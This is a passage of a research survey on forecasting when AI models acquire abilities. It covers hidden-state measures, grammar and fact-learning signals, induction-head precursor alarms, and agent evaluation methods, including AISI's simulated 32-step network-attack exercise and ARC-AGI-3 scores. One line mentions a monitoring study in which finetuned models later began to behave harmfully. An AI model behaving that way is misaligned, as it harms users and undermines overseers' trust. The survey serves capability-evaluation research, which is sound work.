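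Billa also reports typical accuracy on the hard tasks at other points along the rise. The middle columns below are calculated for a rise from −3.7 nats to zero.

| Share of the rise completed | Log-probability per character (nats) | Probability per character | Typical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.8 | 6% | 0–10% |
| 50% | −1.9 | 16% | 0–15% |
| 75% | −0.9 | 40% | 30–65% |
| 90% | −0.4 | 69% | 50–90% |

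An alarm set at 90% of the rise in log-probability would go off at about the time the model learns the task. An alarm set at 25% would go off much earlier, but by then the model may not have learned that the answer is a number. Both thresholds depend on the final log-probability, so a forecaster would have to take them from an earlier run of the same kind, and Billa did not test whether that works.

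Billa looked for a better sign in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token. A measure called RankMe estimates how many independent directions these numbers vary in:

RankMe = exp(−(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + …))

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the singular values scaled to add up to 1, so each is the share of the variation along one direction. RankMe is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 50 if it is spread evenly over 50 directions. RankMe fell sharply between about step 200 and step 1,000 on every task and at every model size, then recovered. On addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic, the low point always came before the model learned the task.

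This order is weaker evidence of a warning than it seems, because the fall happens in the same early period whatever the task and so comes before anything the model learns later. The smallest model also showed the fall on multiplication, though it never learned the hardest version. Billa also found that RankMe did not predict which of the hard tasks the model would learn first.

The same problem appears in two Pythia models that Billa tested on a BIG-bench puzzle about putting objects in order. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% for the first 10,000 steps, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its RankMe reached a low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, and Billa counts the gap between that recovery and step 50,000 as a lead of about 49,000 steps. RankMe also reached its low point at step 32 in the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped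 to 4%. An alarm based on the fall in RankMe would have gone off in both runs.

### Grammar: margin and accuracy rise together

BLiMP is a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP every 100 steps. They also measured the margin, which is the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one.

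On most of the five kinds of grammar analyzed, the margin rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy. The scoring makes this expected, because a model at chance has margins scattered around zero, and any shift in their average immediately turns some wrong answers into right ones. Unlike exact match on a long answer, this test has no floor that hides early progress, so the margin has little chance to move before accuracy does.

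The loss on the training text did not help either. It fell smoothly throughout, while the different kinds of grammar improved at different checkpoints.

Muckatira and colleagues found a different kind of lead. They split the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase, such as "Paula references", appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced lags that long. A developer who can search the training text could therefore treat success on familiar phrases as a sign that the model may soon apply the rule more widely.

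Nobody knows how often that sign would give a false alarm. From BLiMP's 67 kinds of sentence pair, the researchers kept only those on which accuracy for unfamiliar phrases eventually reached 80%, and they also dropped one kind that showed no lag. A test for false alarms would need the excluded kinds that had plenty of familiar phrases but never reached 80% on the unfamiliar ones.

### Facts: a forecast from the training text

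The longest lead comes from a forecast made before training, using only statistics of the training text. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) used these statistics to predict when Pythia models would learn particular facts. Each fact has a right answer and a wrong alternative. The predictor measures how strongly the text favours the right answer, based on the answer's overall frequency, how often it follows the preceding token, and how often it follows the preceding two tokens. A fact counts as learned once the right answer's log-probability exceeds the alternative's by at least a fixed amount and continues to do so.

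The forecast errors were 0.77, 0.95 and 0.96 doublings of training time for models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, or a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9. If the forecast for a fact is step 10,000, the model might typically learn it at around step 5,000 or step 19,000. This was better than forecasting the same step for every fact, but that is a weak baseline. The forecast also concerns a margin in likelihood and does not predict when the model would start to write the fact down when asked.

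A controlled experiment by Picozzi shows why early movement of the margin, the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong answers, is a poor guide to timing. Picozzi created an artificial language and randomly assigned facts to shallow or deep evidence. For a deep fact, only longer sequences of tokens distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Among the facts that models learned early, the deep ones took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn as the shallow ones. Yet the margin began to move no later for deep facts than for shallow ones, though not necessarily towards the right answer, so a forecaster who saw it move could not tell whether the model was about to learn the fact or needed about four times as long.

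Loss on held-out text was a better predictor than training steps of how many facts a model would know. The 70-million and 160-million-parameter models typically differed by two facts out of 300 at equal loss, and by about three times as many at equal training steps. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes reach a given score at about the same loss, but a forecaster cannot tell from the count which facts a model will learn next.

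### Induction heads

For one ability, researchers know which part of the network has to form first. If the name "Zorvex Quill" appears in a text and "Zorvex" appears again later, a trained model will predict "Quill", even though it has never seen the name before. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" carries the information that it followed "Zorvex". When "Zorvex" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find "Quill" and makes it more likely as the next token.

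*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, found that induction heads form abruptly early in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this happened between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. The models' use of earlier text, measured as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, improved sharply at the same time.

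Olsson and colleagues checked that the shift did not coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings, and saw the same shift in small models trained on different data. They also compared the log-likelihood of individual tokens before and after the shift. The models became better at predicting tokens that repeated an earlier pattern and worse at predicting tokens that broke one. These gains and losses partly cancel in the average, which is one reason the shift leaves only a small bump in the overall loss.

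Another experiment supports the idea that the ability depends on the previous-token head forming first. Olsson and colleagues built the head's contribution directly into the attention calculation, so that a single layer could copy. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula uses batch and context sizes to predict when induction heads form, also compared three ways of detecting the change: the attention a head gives to the token it should copy, the correct token's rank among all 50,257 possible tokens, and accuracy, which counts only first place. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other two because a move from last place to second does not affect it. But all three changed abruptly at around the same time, so even the rank, which reflects every small gain, gave little warning.

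### A jump in the likelihood itself

Howe measured copying by the copy advantage, the gain in log-likelihood when a model reads a random sequence for the second time. In the Pythia models, the copy advantage was 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion training tokens, which makes the right token about 2% more likely. At the next checkpoint studied, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, which makes the right token about 16,000 times more likely. Log-likelihood is a smooth metric that should reveal gradual progress, but it showed almost none at the last checkpoint before the jump.

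As with the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw, the gain may have been gradual between checkpoints, which here are a billion tokens apart.

The previous-token head had already formed by the earlier checkpoint. Howe measured the share of attention that the strongest such head in the early layers gives to the preceding token, and this score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level. In the OLMo models, the head also formed before the copying ability. In the first generation, the score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, when the copy advantage was 0.71 nats, and the advantage passed 2 nats by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when there was no copy advantage. The ability was present at the next checkpoint, at 21 billion, so the true lead could be anything up to about 20 billion tokens.

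Researchers cannot use public models to test how well such a signal forecasts an individual run. The Pythia models that Howe examined all use the same batch and context sizes, and all acquired the ability at the same checkpoint, so any signal that appears before that checkpoint looks equally good.

### Thirty runs with one recipe

Howe therefore trained the 30 models described earlier, two-layer transformers with different random seeds, on an artificial language. In this language, each token depends on the one before it, and some passages repeat at varying distances. The event to forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats, a 7.4-fold gain in probability, at two evaluations in a row. It occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

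The precursor alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Its median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the run, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. The other alarm went off when the training loss fell below 2.077 nats. Howe chose that threshold by trying many on the same runs and keeping the best, which a forecaster could not have done.

Even so, its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the event. Both alarms had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event times, where 1 would mean they put the runs in exactly the right order. But an alarm can rank runs almost perfectly without giving any warning, by going off as each event happens. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was the wrong test.

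The likelihood of copying did no better as an early sign. The copy advantage had a small rise before it jumped, but the rise and the jump were unrelated in timing (rank correlation −0.03).

A lead of 975 steps is less useful than it appears, because the runs were so alike that all 30 events fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Someone who had seen a few earlier runs could have forecast step 6,525 for every new run before it started, with an error of at most 875 steps. The precursor gives a narrower range. Howe used the errors on 15 of the runs to set a range 300 steps wide, and it contained the event in all of the other 15.

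The timing of the event also varied barely enough across seeds for the test to be meaningful. Howe had decided beforehand that the latest event should come at least 1.3 times as late as the earliest, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

### Runs that cannot learn to copy

Howe counted false alarms in 15 runs of two kinds. In ten, the model trained on the same language without any repeated passages, so copying was never useful. In the other five, the model had only one layer, too few for an induction head. None of the 15 models learned to copy, and the precursor alarm did not go off in any run.

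Howe had expected previous-token heads to form without repetition too, and had thought the alarm would need a second condition to screen them out. But they did not form, because the language was too simple. The next token depended only on the current one, so attending to earlier tokens did not improve a model's predictions.

In what Howe calls the trap language, looking back at the previous token is useful whether or not anything repeats, because that token helps determine the next one. The precursor alarm produced ten false alarms out of ten in this language, between steps 650 and 4,400. On its own, the alarm was not enough to distinguish a head that would support copying from one that served another purpose.

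Ordinary text probably resembles the trap language more than the simple one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) notes that models can learn previous-token heads for reasons unrelated to copying, such as joining the tokens that make up a word. In its experiments, models trained with a method that gives no credit for predicting tokens that copying would supply did not show the usual abrupt change.

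Howe's remedy was to raise the alarm only when the previous-token score and a small copy advantage are both present at the same evaluation. The copy advantage alone was unreliable, giving a brief false signal in two of the ten trap-language runs that learned to copy. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In the ten trap-language runs that learned to copy, it ranked the event times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

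A small rise in likelihood therefore became useful only alongside evidence of the mechanism behind it. In the simpler language, the same rise had given no information about timing.

Howe calls the false-alarm rates certified, but they rest on few runs. Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Across the whole study, the rule suited to each language gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Howe designed all 33, so they test the rules only against the kinds of failure that Howe thought of.

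The number of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count by checkpoint or by run. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports five false positives, 2.0% of the checkpoints that should have raised no alarm. All five came from runs in which the model later began to behave harmfully, so counting by run would make them early warnings.

### Blind tests and a proportional rule

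Howe fixed the simple precursor rule and recorded it publicly before testing it on new runs, whereas many results in this field come from rules that researchers adjusted after seeing the data. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm.

The first test used a wider model and a language with fewer repetitions, and the forecast range contained the event in all ten runs. The second used a new language of the same type, and the range contained the event in nine of ten runs. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each included only three blocked runs. Howe recorded the rules in a public code repository, not with an independent registry.

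The fixed interval no longer held when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. A lead of 975 steps would become about 2,200 or 2,300, far outside the forecast range.

Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a nearly constant proportion of the time to the event. The median was 84.3%, and the values ranged from 73.9% to 89.8%. This gives a rule that applies at different training speeds:

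*t*(event) ≈ 1.19 × *t*(alarm)

Howe found the pattern after seeing the 80 runs, then fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate. The event fell within that range in all five runs.

Five runs is a small sample, and the range is wide. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the proportional rule forecasts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range of nearly 1,400 steps is almost as wide as the spread of events in the original 30 runs. The proportional rule can still work after a change in training recipe that makes the fixed interval inaccurate, but its forecast for any one run is less precise.

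The rule also limits how much warning is possible. If the alarm always comes 84% of the way to the event, a developer who needs 100 days of training to reach an ability will get the alarm on day 84, leaving 16 days of warning. Howe does not know why the proportion is so stable, or whether it would hold for other abilities or larger models.

### Signals that failed

Howe also tested warning signals for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. The tests used 466 training runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Interventions in some runs changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100.

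When the training recipe stayed the same, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before grokking. When Howe applied it to runs with interventions, it gave no lead. The forecaster had avoided false alarms by relying on features such as the overall size of the network's weights, and the interventions changed those features. A simpler signal still gave a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps when the recipe changed, but it was prone to false alarms.

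On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster worked at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Runs that never grokked showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. Another signal at first showed a lead of 34,200 steps, but in a follow-up test that Howe specified in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs and responded mostly to the interventions rather than to whether grokking was near.

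Researchers already understand a precursor to copying, but they have only a few candidates for other abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study of models that fill in missing words, in which attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before scores on a grammar benchmark improved. In another study, the circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau. Researchers usually identify such a precursor by analyzing a finished model and then tracing the mechanism back through earlier checkpoints, which they can't do for an ability that no model has yet acquired. Howe adds that a laboratory training one very large model also lacks the repeated runs and the blocked runs that would show how far to trust the warning.

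## Agents and models that reason before answering

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes using thousands of tokens. Developers also build agents, in which software repeatedly prompts a model and lets it run commands, read the results and act again. Answer keys don't contain the long texts that models produce in either case, so forecasters have no obvious substitute for answer log-likelihood. Researchers have mostly turned to repeated sampling and counts of partial progress.

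### Many routes to one answer

When a model answers directly, the probability of the reference answer is a product over its tokens. A reasoning model first writes some text *r*, so the probability of the answer is a sum over everything it might have written:

P(answer | question) = sum over all *r* of P(*r* | question) × P(answer | question, *r*)

The probability that a model reasons its way to the correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of every argument that leads there, and no program can add up so many terms. If a model typically gives each token of a 500-token argument a probability of 0.8, that exact argument has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁸. The model may still answer correctly nine times out of ten, because a vast number of other arguments lead to the same answer. The likelihood of worked solutions did track pass rates on GSM8K in the Pythia models, but their developers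 had not trained them to reason at length.

If an evaluator samples a few hundred reasoning texts and averages the probability of the reference answer after each one, the result will not be much smoother than the pass rate. Reasoning usually ends by stating an answer, so most of these probabilities will be close to 0 or 1.

Outsiders often can't do even this, because many developers don't release token probabilities and some also hide the reasoning. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize tested the model in two setups, one of which carried the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form the evaluators could not see.

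The remaining option is sampling, which takes more attempts the rarer success is. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calculates how many samples an evaluator needs to see a model reproduce a passage with small changes at least once. For a 95% chance of at least one success, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts if the true rate is one in 1,000, and about three million if it is one in a million. PassUntil and pass-at-*k* make this many attempts practical for short programs, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@𝑘 Scaling in Large Language Models* looks for ways to reduce the number needed, but a single attempt by an agent can take hours.

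### Milestones and expert choices

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed cheaper estimators in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). If an agent never solved a task in direct attempts, they divided the task into milestones and measured the success rate on each one, starting the agent as if it had already completed the milestones before it. The estimate for the whole task is the product:

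P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2 | milestone 1) × … × P(milestone *n* | milestone *n* − 1)

Suppose an agent passes three milestones 40%, 25% and 10% of the time. Its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1%. In 100 direct attempts, it would have a 37% chance of failing every time. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator would expect 40, 25 and 10 successes, and the estimate's typical error would be about 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.0. The error shrinks because the evaluator tests the later milestones as often as the first, which direct attempts can't do when 60% of them end before the second.

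If the agent could not pass a milestone either, Phuong and colleagues brought in a human expert. At each step they sampled *N* possible actions, sorted them from most to least probable under the model, and had the expert choose the first that would make progress. Choosing the action in position *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for position 1, 1/6 for position 2 and 1/12 for position 3. These factors sum to 1 over all positions. If the expert chooses positions 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or about 0.7%.

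As a last resort, they used the method most similar to answer log-likelihood. They took a human-written solution and multiplied the probabilities the model gave to each token of the solution's actions, given the tool outputs up to that point. This covers only one of very many possible solutions, so it gives a lower bound that may be many orders of magnitude below the model's true success rate.

### How far the estimates miss

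*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone and expert methods on ten tasks that agents could already solve some of the time. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. For each task, the researchers made 100 direct attempts, 100 attempts at each milestone, and three runs in which an expert chose among 16 actions at each step. They graded the direct attempts once by the final answer alone and once by also requiring the agent to have submitted every milestone correctly and in order.

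| Task | Solved (final answer) | Solved (every milestone in order) | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and running a program | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Finding who gave no gift | 48% | 38% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
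| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3% |

The milestone estimate was accurate when the agent had to follow the prescribed route. Only one task's measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, which is what matters to a user or an attacker, the estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and seven measured rates fell outside the interval. Agents could reach the right answer without passing every checkpoint. In one task, the expected route used kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

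The estimate also depends on the starting point of each later milestone. On the program-rewriting task, few attempts passed the first milestone, and those that did had produced poor programs, which hurt the attempts that continued from them. When the team restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the measured 1%.

The expert method was far worse because it halves the estimate even for a step that every sampled action would complete. The doubling task has eight milestones, and accepting the first choice at each gives an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%. This matches the table's figure for the task, which the model solved 96% of the time. The estimates also had little relation to the measured rates, so no fixed correction would make them accurate. Højmark and colleagues explain this by showing that adding enough trivial steps to an easy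 task gives it the same estimate as a hard one.

A biased estimate could still track a trend if the bias stayed the same from one model to the next. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether it does. They expect fixed milestones to capture less of what agents can do as tasks become more complex. The estimate might therefore fall further behind as models improve, and a warning based on it would come late. Nine of their ten tasks also had success rates of at least 25%, whereas Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for tasks that agents almost never solve.

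The same team tried a correction called the Expert Completion Ratio, which estimates a step's success rate as the share of sampled messages that the expert judges would make progress. It averaged 41% across the ten tasks, much closer to the true 58%, but gave 24% on the freon task. Their paper leaves the ratio out and recommends adapting methods that physicists and engineers use to simulate rare events. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, instead predicted each model's rating in head-to-head human comparisons from its release date, then its benchmark scores from the rating. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, by the beginning of 2026, and warned that this might be too low because it ignored gains from using more compute on each answer.

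Multiplying per-step success rates works best where the route is fixed and every step has a known right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests models on a random subset of the steps of a very long puzzle and uses the per-step success rate to estimate the outcome before a full run. The error rate per step hardly changed as the puzzle got longer. Software work is less orderly. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents must keep building on their own earlier code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts. As with the long reasoning tasks described earlier, predicting the completion rate from the per-step rate would also require the number of steps in each task. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 completed more attempts than Gemini 4 Argon (17.8% against 10.1%), but Argon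 solved more tasks at least once in four tries (27.5% against 24.6%).

### Sixteen steps out of 32

One recent success did follow visible partial progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, the next Anthropic model in the comparison, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

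Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, five to nine weeks later. The step count could have given at most that much warning, since evaluators need time to run the tests, and nobody had publicly set a number of steps that would count as an alarm.

A forecaster also could not have used Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps to predict when a model would first finish all 32. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, *q*, and an attempt ends at its first failure. The average number of steps is then *q* + *q*² + … + *q*³², and the chance of finishing is *q*³². An average of 16 implies *q* ≈ 0.953 and a 22% chance of finishing, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts, but it finished none. An average of 22 implies a 46% chance, but AISI observed 30%. A forecaster using this formula would have expected success too early, while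 one who waited for the average to approach 32 would have been too late.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the attempts were. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. The improvement came mostly from a few attempts that got past some obstacle and then finished. A forecaster would therefore want to know how far the best attempts got and where the others stopped. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, and a success rate for each would show which milestone was holding a model back.

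Partial progress also depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI found separately that fixed token budgets can understate what agents can do, especially newer ones, which gain more from extra tokens. Forecasts based on step counts at a small budget could therefore put full completion later than a well-funded attacker would achieve it.

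AISI also tracked a smoother quantity, the length of cyber task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes. At the estimated pace, reaching the exercise's 20 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 29 months, but Mythos Preview finished the exercise about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

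The comparison is rough, because 3 successes in 10 is a lower bar than 80% and the length estimates allow only 2.5 million tokens per task. But the trend predicted gains too late even by its own measure, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded it. Mythos Preview also completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the measure can show little further progress.

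A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second exercise, which the earlier checkpoint had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who tested only released models would not have anticipated either change.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software it uses to test every developer's models.

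The scoring rule hides early progress more than a count of solved levels would. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline's action count by the model's and squaring the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, one that takes five times as many gets 4%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. A forecaster might therefore have expected a model's action counts to fall steadily while its score was still close to zero.

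Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models might solve games but would need far more exploration than people. Instead, it found that a model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person, a pattern it calls more binary-like. In OpenAI's preferred setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If most models never go through a stage of solving games inefficiently, action counts give little warning of a sudden gain.

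No smooth measure published before the rise appears to have forecast it. The closest thing to a warning was the benchmark score itself. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor at OpenAI, had reached 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in late July, a figure that Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, repeats. On a log-odds scale, a straight line through the March score of 0.5% and the July score gives between 60% and 68% for early September, depending on the day in March, which is close to Astra's 62.7%. But this calculation and its scale were chosen after the result was known, and the scores come from different developers' models. The line would also have given only about six weeks' notice, when the score was already 30%. It could not have been drawn in March, when there was only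 one score.

Some of the hidden ability depended on the harness, the software around the model. On 29 July, five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With the two settings, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

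The same kind of setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, raised Astra's score from 62.7% on the Standard harness to 99.9%. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness and 30.16% without it. A forecaster who had tried several harnesses on the models available in July might have anticipated most of the September score, though ARC Prize's like-for-like figures would not have changed.
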